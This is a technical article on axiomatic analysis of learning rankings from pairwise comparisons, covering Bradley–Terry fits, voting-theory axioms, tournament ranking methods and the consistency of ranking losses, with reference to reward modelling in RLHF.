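# Axiomatic analysis of learning from pairwise comparisons before RLHF

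## Rankings learned from comparisons, and what an axiom tests

Many systems learn a ranking, or a score for each option, from answers to questions like "which of these two is better?". Chess organisations rate players from data of this kind, and researchers have used it to rank wines, patients waiting for a kidney and the outcomes of traffic accidents. Statisticians have had methods for turning such answers into scores since the 1920s. Voting theory, which is much older, supplies axioms, which are conditions that a method for combining opinions should meet on every possible input. Axiomatic analysis of these statistical methods means treating each one as a voting rule and working out which axioms it meets.

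Most of the theory of learning from pairwise comparisons predates reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which now makes it important. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a language model's responses, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model gives any response a score, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

### From counts to utilities

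In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published an example with sixty voters and three options. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) presents it as a choice among crime policies: hire more police (a), lengthen prison sentences (b), or train ex-convicts (c). Each cell in the table below gives the number of voters who preferred the row's policy to the column's.

| | over a | over b | over c | total wins |
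|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| b | 27 | – | 42 | 69 |
| c | 35 | 18 | – | 53 |

One majority prefers policy a to policy b, another prefers b to c, and yet another prefers c to a. Any ranking of the three therefore contradicts at least one majority, and it is not obvious which one to overrule.

The things people compare are called *alternatives*. A table like this one is a *comparison dataset*, which records, for each ordered pair of alternatives (x, y), how many times people chose x over y. This dataset is *balanced* because every pair has the same number of comparisons (sixty), but real datasets rarely are. One can also draw the data as a directed graph, with a point for each alternative and an arrow from x to y if anyone chose x over y. Each arrow is weighted by the number of times people made that choice.

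The usual statistical approach gives each alternative a number, its utility, and supposes that people perceive utilities with some random error. Asked about a and b, a person names whichever looks better at that moment. This is a *random utility model*, and it reduces to one equation:

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = F(u_a - u_b).$$

Here F increases from 0 to 1 as the utility gap grows, with F(t) + F(−t) = 1, so equal utilities give even odds. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, F is the logistic function, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In the *Thurstone–Mosteller model*, F is the normal distribution function, which follows from normally distributed errors. A utility gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning under Bradley–Terry and 84% under Thurstone–Mosteller, but the difference is mostly one of scale. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the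 two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

Fitting means choosing the utilities that make the observed answers most probable, the *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE). Write n_xy for the number of times x beat y. If the answers are independent, the logarithm of their probability is, up to a constant,

$$L(u) = \sum_{x \neq y} n_{xy} \, \log F(u_x - u_y).$$

The formula depends only on differences between utilities, so one utility can be set to zero. With u_a = 0, the Bradley–Terry fit to Condorcet's table gives u_b ≈ 0.25 and u_c ≈ −0.11, and the Thurstone–Mosteller fit gives u_b ≈ 0.15 and u_c ≈ −0.07. Both rank b first, a second and c third.

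That ranking contradicts two of the three majorities. It puts b above a, although a won 33 to 27, and a above c, although c won 35 to 25. This happens because each alternative has only one number, which has to account for all its results at once. Alternative c beat a by ten votes, but a won fifteen more votes against b than c did, and this indirect evidence outweighs the direct contest. Under Bradley–Terry, setting the derivative of L to zero shows that, at the best fit, each alternative's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. On balanced data, the order of the utilities is therefore the order of total wins, here 69 for b, 58 for a and 53 for c.

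A finite best fit does not always exist. If c had lost all its comparisons, lowering u_c would always raise the likelihood, so the estimate would go to minus infinity. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) uses a condition that guarantees a finite, unique Bradley–Terry estimate. The condition is that however the alternatives are split into two groups, each group has a member that beat some member of the other. In the graph, this means that every alternative can be reached from every other by following arrows.

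### The same fit as a loss function

People who train machine-learning models rarely speak of maximising a likelihood. They minimise a loss, a penalty for each training example that the model gets wrong. Under Bradley–Terry the two are the same calculation. The logistic function satisfies −log F(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), so the utilities that maximise L are those that minimise

$$\sum_{x \neq y} n_{xy} \, \log\left(1 + e^{-(u_x - u_y)}\right).$$

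This is the logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) use the equivalence in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* to apply voting theory to reward-model training. A comparison that the utilities predict with confidence adds almost nothing to the loss, while one that goes against a large utility gap adds roughly the size of the gap. On Condorcet's table, the total loss is 124.8 when all three utilities are equal and 123.3 at the best fit. A model with a separate probability for each pair could lower it to 118.7. Most of what the voters agreed on cannot be represented by three utilities, because the majority preferences form a cycle and any assignment of utilities ranks the options without one.

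Minimising logistic loss with a free score for each alternative therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, whether or not the user assumes random utilities. Logistic loss then fails any axiom that the Bradley–Terry estimate fails. A different F gives a different loss. The Thurstone–Mosteller loss, −log F(t) with the normal F, grows with the square of the gap when a comparison strongly contradicts the fitted scores, and it can in principle produce a different ranking.

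### Voters, majorities and two old rules

The table of counts does not record who gave which answer. Suppose the answers come from *voters*, each with their own ranking. The majority preferences can then form a cycle even though each voter is consistent. The lecture notes *Voting Rules* by Procaccia and Singh (2026) give an example with three voters, whose rankings are a ≻ b ≻ c, c ≻ a ≻ b, and b ≻ c ≻ a. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

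Even when majorities form no cycle, the result can be disputed. Young reports another of Condorcet's examples, an election with eighty-one voters and three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, and Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Peter is the *Condorcet winner*, the alternative that beats every other one by majority. *Copeland's rule*, which ranks alternatives by their number of majority victories, puts Peter first with two, then Paul with one, then Jack with none.

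The *Borda count* ranks alternatives by total pairwise wins over all voters. With three candidates, this is the same as giving two points for each first place and one for each second. Paul has 109, Peter 101 and Jack 33, so Paul wins. Condorcet thought this absurd. According to Young, he objected that Borda's method uses votes about Jack to decide between Peter and Paul. It does, since Paul trails Peter by one vote in their own contest but gains nine on him in the contests with Jack. Whether this is a fault depends on how one interprets a margin. A defender of Borda can reply that a majority of one in eighty-one is weak evidence, and that Paul's wider margin over Jack is information too.

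The three crime policies have no Condorcet winner, and Copeland's rule ties them at one victory each. The Borda count and the Bradley–Terry fit both rank them in the order b, a, c.

### Four axioms

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, the work from 2020 with the central theorems on fitted utilities, test random utility models against four axioms. In plain words they are:

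- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone favours a over b, the output ranks a above b.
- *Monotonicity*: extra comparisons that a wins against b never lower a or raise b in the output.
- *Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC): if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, the output is that ranking. When they form a cycle, any output is acceptable.
- *Separability*: if two datasets each yield a above b, so does the merged dataset.

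The formal versions are more careful, especially for Pareto efficiency, because a table of counts doesn't show whether everyone prefers one alternative to another. An axiom must hold on every possible input, so even one rare dataset is enough to show that a method violates it. Condorcet's election shows that the Borda count violates PMC, because the majorities form the ranking Peter, Paul, Jack and the Borda count returns a different one. The Borda count does satisfy separability, because total wins add up when two datasets merge. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on F, maximum likelihood estimates satisfy Pareto efficiency and monotonicity but violate PMC and separability.

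### Recovering a truth, or settling a disagreement

The statistical reason to trust a ranking method is that it recovers a true ranking from noisy answers. Young gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two options, one of which really is better, where each person judges correctly 60% of the time. A 55 to 45 vote is then about 58 times more probable if the majority is right than if it is wrong. By the Condorcet jury theorem, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of independent voters grows, provided each is right more often than not. Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026) derive this theorem from the law of large numbers in *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*.

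With three alternatives, the answer starts to depend on the noise model. Condorcet assumed that every voter judges every pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half. The most probable true ranking is then the one that agrees with the most individual votes. For the crime policies that is b, c, a, which agrees with 104 of the 180 votes, while the Bradley–Terry order b, a, c agrees with 94. Maximum likelihood gives both rankings from the same table. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, point out that a single p for all pairs does not reflect how strongly people prefer one alternative to another, which utilities capture. In Condorcet's model, b's 42 to 18 win over c is evidence only that b belongs above c, whereas in a utility model it is also evidence that c has low utility, so it affects the comparison of c with a.

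Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, showed that every voting rule is the maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model if voters' errors may depend on one another. Even with independent errors, this holds for the Borda count and all other rules that award points by position. Being a maximum likelihood estimator is therefore little reason by itself to prefer a rule. The case for the rule depends on whether the noise model is believable and whether there is a correct answer for voters to be mistaken about.

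The axiomatic justification for a method is that it treats any input acceptably, even when people want different things and none of them is mistaken. This justification does not assume that a true ranking exists. However, axioms seldom single out one method. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) describe the axiomatic and truth-seeking approaches as in a sense competing, and point out that natural combinations of axioms are impossible to satisfy together, so axioms alone cannot settle which rule is best. But Young argues that under suitable conditions, the search for the truth and the search for a fair compromise lead to the same rule. Noothigattu and colleagues value axioms partly because a method that meets them still cannot go wrong in certain ways, even if the statistical assumptions about noise are false.

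Those assumptions are weakest under *pooling*, which means fitting one model to many people's comparisons instead of a separate model to each person's. Researchers pool because it gives more data per parameter and spares each person a long questionnaire, and sometimes because a joint verdict is the aim. But suppose that sixty people always prefer a to b and forty always prefer b to a. The pooled count is 60 to 40, so the Bradley–Terry gap is log 1.5, about 0.41. Under the model, each person picks a with probability 0.6, although nobody in the group chooses randomly. Asking each person ten times instead of once changes the count to 600 to 400 and leaves the gap unchanged. A hundred people who each picked a with probability 0.6 would produce the same data on average, so researchers cannot tell error from disagreement using the pooled counts alone.

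The fitted model represents the three consistent voters from *Voting Rules* less well. Their pooled comparisons give every alternative the same number of wins, so the fitted utilities are all equal and the model predicts even odds for every comparison, although each voter has firm preferences.

Noothigattu and colleagues call pooling a "leap of faith", since the noise model was meant for a single decision maker with imprecise perception, and conclude that this makes normative analysis especially important. Pooling removes the usual argument that the fitted ranking is right, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong, so the method has to be examined as a way of combining opinions. The same is true of RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward modelling treats the people who supply comparisons as interchangeable,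 and their conflicts as noise around a common standard. When those people hold different values, fitting the reward model means deciding whose preferences prevail.

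## Axioms for ranking competitors from match results, 1929 to 2018

### Zermelo's chess ratings

The Bradley–Terry model began as a way to rate chess players. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave each player x a positive number π_x and supposed that x beats y with probability π_x/(π_x + π_y). He called these numbers *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths (Newman 2023, *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*). Each strength is the exponential of a utility, π = e^u, so his formula is the logistic one, and he fitted it by maximum likelihood. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952.

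Chess organisers already had a simpler method, which gave a point for a win and half a point for a draw. This works well when everyone plays everyone, but if a tournament ends early, or players meet only part of the field, a player can score well by facing weak opponents. The fitted strengths correct for this, and the derivative of the likelihood shows how.

Write W_a for the number of games a won, counting a draw as half a win for each side, and m_ay = n_ay + n_ya for the number of games between a and y. For the logistic function, the derivative of log F(t) is 1 − F(t). Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to a's utility therefore gives

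$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_a} = \sum_{y} n_{ay}\bigl(1 - F(u_a - u_y)\bigr) - \sum_{y} n_{ya} F(u_a - u_y) = W_a - \sum_{y} m_{ay} F(u_a - u_y).$$

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

$$W_a = \sum_{y} m_{ay} F(u_a - u_y).$$

The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, so predicted and actual wins match, as they did in the fit to Condorcet's table. The cancellation that produces this match depends on the logistic function. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, each game's weight in the condition depends on the utility gap, and predicted and actual wins generally differ.

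### Balanced and unbalanced schedules

Now suppose that the data are balanced, with m games for every pair. Adding m·F(0) = m/2 to both sides of the identity gives

$$W_a + \tfrac{m}{2} = m \sum_{\text{all } y} F(u_a - u_y),$$

where the sum now includes a itself. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of u_a whichever alternative a is. An alternative with more wins therefore has a higher utility, and alternatives with equal wins have equal utilities. So on balanced data the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins, which is the Borda order. Zermelo had already established this in 1929, as González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014) note in *Paired comparisons analysis*, an axiomatic comparison of tournament rankings. Researchers working on reward models rediscovered it almost a century later.

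The proof doesn't require a fully balanced schedule. If a has played each of the other players as many times as b has, the same argument shows that a and b are ranked by wins, however irregular the rest of the schedule is.

The two orders can differ when players have different schedules. Suppose a wins six of ten games against b, b wins twenty-four of thirty against c, and a and c never play each other.

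| | games | wins | share won | Bradley–Terry utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.41 |
| b | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 |
| c | 30 | 6 | 20% | −1.39 |

Player b has the most wins and the highest share of games won, but most of b's wins came against c. The fitted utilities rank a first. They place a above b by log(6/4) and b above c by log(24/6), and these gaps reproduce every player's number of wins exactly. Ranking by total wins also ties a with c, although a won most of its games against b and c lost heavily to b.

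Hunter's condition for a finite estimate is that, however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. It goes back to Lester Ford's 1957 article *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons*. If one group won every game against the rest, raising all its utilities by the same amount would make those wins more probable without changing the probabilities of games within either group, so the likelihood would have no finite maximum. When the condition holds, moving the utilities apart without limit makes some observed result almost impossible, so the likelihood falls towards zero and its maximum lies at finite utilities. Once one utility is fixed at zero, the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum.

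### Other ways to allow for opponents

In 1980, the economist Ariel Rubinstein gave an axiomatic justification for ranking players by their number of wins. He considered tournaments in which every pair plays once, and one of his axioms was that the order of two players should not depend on games between others. Most later work dropped the assumption that every pair plays once. Csató (2014), in *Methodological and applicational issues of paired comparison based ranking*, points to a 1998 survey of scoring methods by Pavel Chebotarev and Elena Shamis, and to González-Díaz and colleagues, who tested several methods against fourteen properties.

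Besides the Bradley–Terry estimate, four methods matter here. Let s_a be a's wins minus a's losses.

- *Row sum* ranks players by s_a. On balanced data this is the order of total wins.
- *Least squares* chooses ratings q whose differences come as close as possible to the average results, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. At the solution, a player's rating equals the average rating of the opponents, counted once per game, plus the player's own average result.
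- *Generalised row sum*, which Chebotarev introduced in 1989, lies between these two. Its ratings satisfy x_a = (1 + εmn)s_a + ε Σ_y m_ay(x_y − x_a), where n is the number of players and m the largest number of games between any pair. The parameter ε sets how much the opponents' strength counts. As ε shrinks to zero the ratings approach the row sums, and as it grows they approach a multiple of the least squares ratings.
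- *Fair bets* gives each player a positive rating v with v_a Σ_y n_ya = Σ_y n_ay v_y. One can imagine that every loser pays the winner an amount equal to the loser's own rating. The solution is the set of ratings at which everybody breaks even.

The least squares recursion resembles the Buchholz score, a chess tie-break based on the points of a player's opponents. A working-paper version, *Paired Comparisons Analysis* (2011), presented a "recursive Buchholz" ranking as new and rated it alongside maximum likelihood. The published article identifies it as a form of least squares.

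These methods also differ in the data they can handle. According to Csató, row sum and generalised row sum always have a unique solution, and least squares has one whenever games link all the players, regardless of who won. Fair bets, like the Bradley–Terry estimate, needs Ford's condition. In an example that *Paired comparisons analysis* credits to Chebotarev, players 1 to 4 all play each other and the lower-numbered player always wins, while player 5 plays only one game and beats player 4. Players 1 and 5 are both unbeaten, and one approach in the literature treats them as incomparable, even though player 1 beat three opponents and player 5 beat only the weakest. Least squares ranks player 1 first, players 2 and 5 level, then player 3 and player 4, while Bradley–Terry has no finite estimate.

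### Which method meets which axiom

The table below covers six of the properties that González-Díaz and colleagues studied, and self-consistency, which Chebotarev and Shamis introduced in 1997. The results for the first four methods draw on Csató (2017), *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*, and Csató (2014), *Additive and multiplicative properties of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, which report many of the earlier findings. For generalised row sum, the table uses ε = 1/(m(n − 2)), as González-Díaz and colleagues did.

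| Axiom | Row sum | Gen. row sum | Least squares | Fair bets | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inversion*: reversing every result reverses the ranking | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *Homogeneity*: multiplying every count by the same number changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Flatness preservation*: if everyone ties in two datasets, everyone ties in the merged one | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
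| *Score consistency*: on balanced data, the order is that of total wins | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *Self-consistency*: an obviously better record earns a higher rank | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *Order preservation*: a player ahead of another in two datasets stays ahead after merging, if within each dataset all players have played equally often | yes | no | no | no | no |
| *Independence of irrelevant matches*: the order of two players ignores games between others | yes | no | no | no | no |

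For Bradley–Terry, the first five entries follow from the win-count identity. Reversing all results changes the sign of every utility, and multiplying all counts by the same factor does not change the equations. All utilities are equal exactly when every player has won half their games, and if this holds in two sets of results, it also holds when they are merged. The fourth entry is the theorem proved above.

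To prove self-consistency, suppose two players, a and b, have played equally often, and their games can be paired so that in each pair a did at least as well as b against an opponent ranked at least as high, with a strict advantage in at least one pair. If a's utility were no higher than b's, the model would predict no more wins for a than for b in any pair, and fewer wherever a's opponent was stronger. But each player's predicted wins equal their actual wins, and a won at least as many as b. The two players would therefore need identical results against equally strong opponents, which contradicts a's strict advantage. So a has the higher utility.

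Fair bets fails because it treats wins and losses differently. Its equation uses the strength of the opponents a player has beaten, but only the number of the player's losses. Two players with identical wins and the same number of losses therefore tie, even if one lost to the champion and the other to the weakest player. Fair bets can also rank players differently from total wins when everyone plays everyone. In one of Csató's examples, four players meet once each: a beats b, b beats d, c beats both a and d, and the other two games are draws. Players a and b have 1.5 points each, but fair bets rates b at 7/32 and a at 5/32, because b drew with the winner, c, while a drew with last-placed d.

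Under least squares, a competitor's rating can fall after a win, which the table does not show. If a beats b and b beats c, one game each, the three ratings are 1, 0 and −1. If a then beats c too, they become 2/3, 0 and −2/3. Least squares fits each win to a gap of 1, and a was already 2 above c, so the new result pulls their ratings together. Under Bradley–Terry, an extra win cannot lower the winner's place, as Noothigattu and colleagues proved in 2020 for fitted utilities more generally.

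González-Díaz and colleagues conclude that maximum likelihood is among the best-performing methods and that generalised row sum also does well. Their judgement depends on how much each axiom matters, not on how many a method meets, since in the table row sum meets six of the axioms and Bradley–Terry only five. They call independence of irrelevant matches "a property one would rather not have" when players face different opponents.

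### Why no method can have both

*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2018) proves that no scoring method is both self-consistent and independent of irrelevant matches. The proof uses only four players and four games: a and b draw, b and c draw, a and d draw, and d beats c. Players a and c never meet, and neither do b and d.

Competitors a and c both played b and d. Both drew with b, but a drew with d while c lost to d, so self-consistency requires a to rank above c. Similarly, b and d both played a and c. Both drew with a, but d beat c while b only drew with c, so d must rank above b.

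That leaves a and b, who each have two draws. Suppose b ranked level with a or higher. Since d is above b and a is above c, d would also be above c. Player a drew with b and d, while b drew with a and c. Since b would be at least as strong as a, and d stronger than c, a would have the same results against stronger opponents. Self-consistency would then put a above b, which contradicts the supposition, so a must rank above b.

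If only the result between c and d changes, so that c beats d, the new tournament is the old one with a and b swapped and c and d swapped. The same argument then puts b above a. But neither a nor b played in the changed match, so independence of irrelevant matches requires their order to stay the same. No method can therefore satisfy both axioms.

The ratings below are for the original tournament, with generalised row sum at ε = 1/2 and the Bradley–Terry utilities centred on zero.

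| | points | row sum | gen. row sum | least squares | fair bets | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.89 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.30 |
| b | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.188 | −0.30 |
| c | 0.5 | −1 | −1.25 | −0.375 | 0.063 | −0.89 |

Only row sum ties a and b. In the other four columns, a ranks above b because it drew with d, but b ranks above a if c wins the last game instead.

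This example shows that the conflict remains even when every player has the same number of games, no pair meets more than once, and every result is a win, loss or draw. The conflict disappears with three players, because every game then includes at least one of any two players. It also disappears on balanced data, where total wins satisfies both axioms. With a full schedule, a and b have met the same third players equally often, so there is no difference in opposition to correct for.

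For incomplete schedules, Csató finds self-consistency harder to dispute than independence. A draw with a strong player is a better result than a draw with a weak one, and games between other players are part of the evidence about who is strong. If self-consistency is weakened so that equal results against stronger opponents need not earn a higher rank, row sum meets both axioms, but players with easy schedules keep their advantage. Csató prefers to restrict independence to certain schedules. If the players in a group have each met any given outsider equally often, generalised row sum and least squares order the group's members independently of games among outsiders, and the outsiders independently of games within the group.

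Independence of irrelevant matches is a weaker requirement than Condorcet's complaint about the Borda count, which concerned contests involving Peter or Paul. The axiom excludes only contests that involve neither of the two competitors being ranked. The argument for giving up the axiom is most convincing in sport, where "strength" plausibly names one quantity that every game measures. If the comparisons are opinions from people who disagree, a landslide for d over c may come from voters who care about something irrelevant to a and b, but a self-consistent method still counts it as evidence about a and b.

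*Coronavirus and sports leagues* (Csató, 2021) considers how to rank teams when a season stops partway, a practical problem for leagues during the coronavirus pandemic. After twenty-five rounds of the 2019/20 German football season, Borussia Dortmund led RB Leipzig by one point, but Dortmund had more of its difficult games still to come. Its nine remaining opponents had 305 points between them, against 273 for Leipzig's. Csató again gives up independence and recommends generalised row sum, which takes opponents' strength into account. In six major European leagues, he found that the ranking changed little with the weight given to opponents' strength.

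He also adds an axiom that reversing a cycle of results, in which i beat j, j beat k and k beat i, should leave the ranking unchanged. Csató thinks most statistical methods are unlikely to guarantee this, but Bradley–Terry does, because its estimate depends only on the schedule and each player's total wins, and reversing a cycle changes neither.

### Merging two sets of results

Tournament theorists studied a slightly stronger version of separability, which H. Peyton Young had used in 1974 to characterise the Borda count. If a ranks at least as high as b in both datasets, it must also do so after they are merged, and it must rank strictly higher if it did in either dataset. Csató calls this consistency and proves that it implies independence of irrelevant matches, given two conditions that are hard to reject, neutrality and symmetry. Neutrality means that players' names do not matter, and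 symmetry means that everyone ties if every pair is level on results.

The proof merges four datasets so that each pair's results cancel. Take a dataset D in which a ranks level with or above b, and suppose that changing only the games between c and d produces a dataset D′ in which b ranks above a. Merge D′ with three others: D with every result reversed, D with the names a and b exchanged, and D′ with both changes. Symmetry and full additivity imply that reversing the results flips the order of a and b, and exchanging their names also flips it. So b ranks level with or above a in all four datasets and strictly above a in two, and additivity puts b above a in the merged one. But every pair is level on results in the merged data, so symmetry requires a tie, and D′ therefore cannot exist.

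A neutral and symmetric method that accounts for opponents' strength in a self-consistent way therefore cannot be fully additive. In *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*, Csató (2018) showed that self-consistency conflicts even with order preservation, which applies only when all players have played equally often. González-Díaz and colleagues had found that most of the methods they studied violate order preservation, and Csató's theorem explains why this was unavoidable for the self-consistent ones.

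A season in two halves shows the effect. Each half uses the same four-player schedule, but with twenty games per pairing. In the first half, d beats c in all twenty games, a and d split their games evenly, as do b and c, and b beats a by 11 to 9. Bradley–Terry puts a above b by 0.42, because a split its games with d, the dominant player. In the second half, c and d exchange roles, so c beats d in all twenty games, a splits its games with c, and b splits its games with d. Again b beats a by 11 to 9, and the fit puts a above b by 0.42.

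Over the whole season, a and b have the same schedule, so the one with more wins ranks higher. Player b has 42 wins, a has 38, and c and d have 40 each. Player a finishes last despite ranking above b in both halves. If a and b had split their games against each other evenly, every self-consistent method would have ranked a above b in each half but tied them over the season, and a tie is enough to violate order preservation.

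The reversal occurs because a's rating in each half rested on the strength of an opponent who had won twenty games in a row. Results from the other half showed that this opponent was no stronger than the player it had beaten, so a lost that credit when the halves were combined. The choice between the two half-season rankings and the combined one depends on whether c and d really changed in strength between the halves, which cannot be determined from the counts alone.

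A narrower form of additivity holds. If each pair plays the same number of games in both datasets, Csató shows that least squares preserves any order on which the two datasets agree, because the merged ratings are the average of the two sets of ratings. Generalised row sum also does so if ε is divided by the number of datasets merged. With ε fixed, it can fail even when a dataset is merged with a copy of itself. In one three-player example, two players tie at 2.00, but doubling every count gives them ratings of 4.54 and 3.94.

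## Machine learning asks when a loss recovers the majority order, 2010 to 2018

Machine-learning researchers began studying majorities through statistical consistency. A ranking method is *consistent* if its output approaches the best possible ranking as comparisons accumulate. In this literature, the best ranking is usually the one that future comparisons will contradict least often. This standard assumes only that future comparisons come from the same source as past ones. It doesn't require a true order, so it makes sense even when the people supplying the comparisons disagree.

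Write p_ij for the probability that i wins a comparison with j, and μ_ij for the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. The chance that the next comparison contradicts a given ranking is

$$D = \sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} \mu_{ij}\, p_{ji}.$$

Each pair adds the least to D when its majority winner is ranked higher. If the majorities form a ranking, that ranking minimizes every pair's contribution, and therefore D. This holds for any shares μ_ij, as long as every pair is sometimes compared. For data without majority cycles, consistency is therefore the same as pairwise majority consistency (PMC) with unlimited data.

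When the majorities form a cycle, the best ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual comparisons, as in Condorcet's noise model. Finding that ranking is NP-hard in general.

### Why convex losses can miss the majority order

Even without cycles, D is awkward to minimise because it jumps whenever two scores cross and is flat everywhere else. Practitioners replace it with a smoother *surrogate* loss that adds φ(s_i − s_j) for every comparison i won against j, where s is the score and φ is convex and decreasing. Logistic loss, the hinge loss of support vector machines and the exponential loss of boosting all have this form. With only two alternatives, minimising any of these losses puts the majority winner first.

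Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, proved that this guarantee fails with three items. They considered people's weighted comparisons of search results for a query, and deliberately made the problem easy by restricting the data. If, on balance, i beats j and j beats k, then i's net margin over k must be at least the sum of the other two margins. They call such data "low-noise", but later authors used that name for a weaker condition, so *reverse triangle condition* is a clearer label. The condition rules out cycles and makes every indirect comparison support the direct one. No loss of the form above is consistent for all data that meet this condition.

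One set of frequencies from their proofs shows the failure. Out of every 100 comparisons:

| | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 25 | 50 |
| b | 0 | – | 1 |
| c | 24 | 0 | – |

The majority order is a, b, c. Bradley–Terry utilities fitted to these frequencies are 0 for a, −0.79 for c and −3.26 for b, so the fit puts c above b. It gives b an 8% chance of beating c, although b has won every comparison between them. More data in the same proportions would not help. With a million comparisons, b would have beaten c all 10,000 times, and the fitted utilities would be identical.

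The fit puts b and c in the wrong order because so few comparisons are between them. Alternative b lost all 25 of its comparisons with a, which pushes its score far down, while c won 24 of 74 against a, which keeps its score closer to a's. Giving b and c equal scores would raise the total logistic loss per 100 comparisons from 50.1 to 55.5. In slides for the same work, Duchi and colleagues trace the general problem to the shape of a convex loss, which is at least as steep for comparisons that contradict the scores as for those that agree with them. Each minority answer therefore pulls on the scores at least as hard as each majority answer opposing it.

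Duchi and colleagues proved that convex losses fail even with margins that require a wider gap between scores for stronger preferences.

Under the reverse triangle condition, logistic loss can fail to recover the majority order only when the numbers of comparisons are unequal. On balanced data, the win-count identity implies that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks by total wins, and the condition guarantees that this ranking agrees with the majorities.

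The remedy that Duchi and colleagues proposed in 2010 is a linear loss with a penalty on large scores. If a_ij is the average weight of preferences for i over j, the method minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}(s_j - s_i) + \nu \sum_i r(s_i),$$

where r is strictly convex and grows faster than any linear function. With r(s) = s²/2, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_j (a_{ij} - a_{ji}).$$

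Apart from the weights, this is the tournament theorists' row sum method, which scores each item by its wins minus its losses. In the example, a, b and c have net totals of 51, −24 and −27, which rank them in the majority order. Duchi and colleagues proved that, on acyclic data, the loss is consistent exactly when the majority winner of every pair also has the higher net total. The reverse triangle condition implies this.

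They tested the linear loss on MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings by 943 users. Each comparison was a pair of films rated by the same user, weighted by the difference in ratings, and each method learned a scoring rule from features such as genre and average rating. With 160,000 training pairs, the linear method did slightly better, with an average test loss of 0.461 compared with 0.474 for both the hinge and logistic losses, and it won in all but one of the runs. However, weighting by rating differences guarantees the reverse triangle condition, so the experiment tested a case where theory already favoured the linear loss.

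Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, offered a more general solution, which is to aggregate before fitting. They average all the preferences for a query, subtract opposing weights, and charge a convex loss only for the net margin:

$$\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij} - a_{ji},\, 0)\;\varphi(s_i - s_j).$$

Each pair's term in the loss now favours only the majority winner. The loss is consistent whenever average preferences have no cycle, even without a reverse triangle condition. But with logistic φ, the loss approaches zero only as the gaps between scores grow without limit, so their sizes no longer indicate how strong a preference is.

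Aggregation also needs several judgements for the same query. Duchi and colleagues tested a related method on 10,000 Bing search queries, with simulated comparisons and a standard measure of search quality as the target. The method aggregated comparisons into relevance scores and then fitted those scores by regression. It did worse than ordinary logistic loss when it combined only a few comparisons at a time.

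### Three conditions and five algorithms

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, turned from search queries to a fixed set of alternatives and asked which existing algorithms find the ranking with least disagreement. The algorithms work from *win fractions*, the share of comparisons between i and j that i won. A pair compared ten times therefore has the same weight as one compared a thousand times, which in effect balances the data. In the example above, the fractions are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 0.68 for a over c, and a Bradley–Terry fit to them returns the majority order. However, a pair compared only once contributes a fraction of 0 or 1, as if the result were certain.

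They studied three conditions on the probabilities p_ij, each weaker than the one before:

- *Bradley–Terry*: p_ij is the logistic function of a utility difference.
- *Low noise*: whenever i beats j by majority, i has the higher total of win probabilities, Σ_k p_ik > Σ_k p_jk.
- *Generalised low noise*: there are weights α_k, one for each opponent, such that whenever i beats j by majority, Σ_k α_k p_ik > Σ_k α_k p_jk.

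Bradley–Terry implies the low-noise condition because an alternative with higher utility does better against every opponent. The low-noise condition is the generalised condition with all weights equal.

The totals in the low-noise condition are Borda totals, so the condition requires the majority winner of each pair to have the higher Borda total. It holds exactly when the majorities form a ranking and the Borda count returns that ranking. This has little to do with noise in the ordinary sense. In Condorcet's election with Peter, Paul and Jack, Peter beats Paul but has the lower total, which violates the condition no matter how carefully each voter voted.

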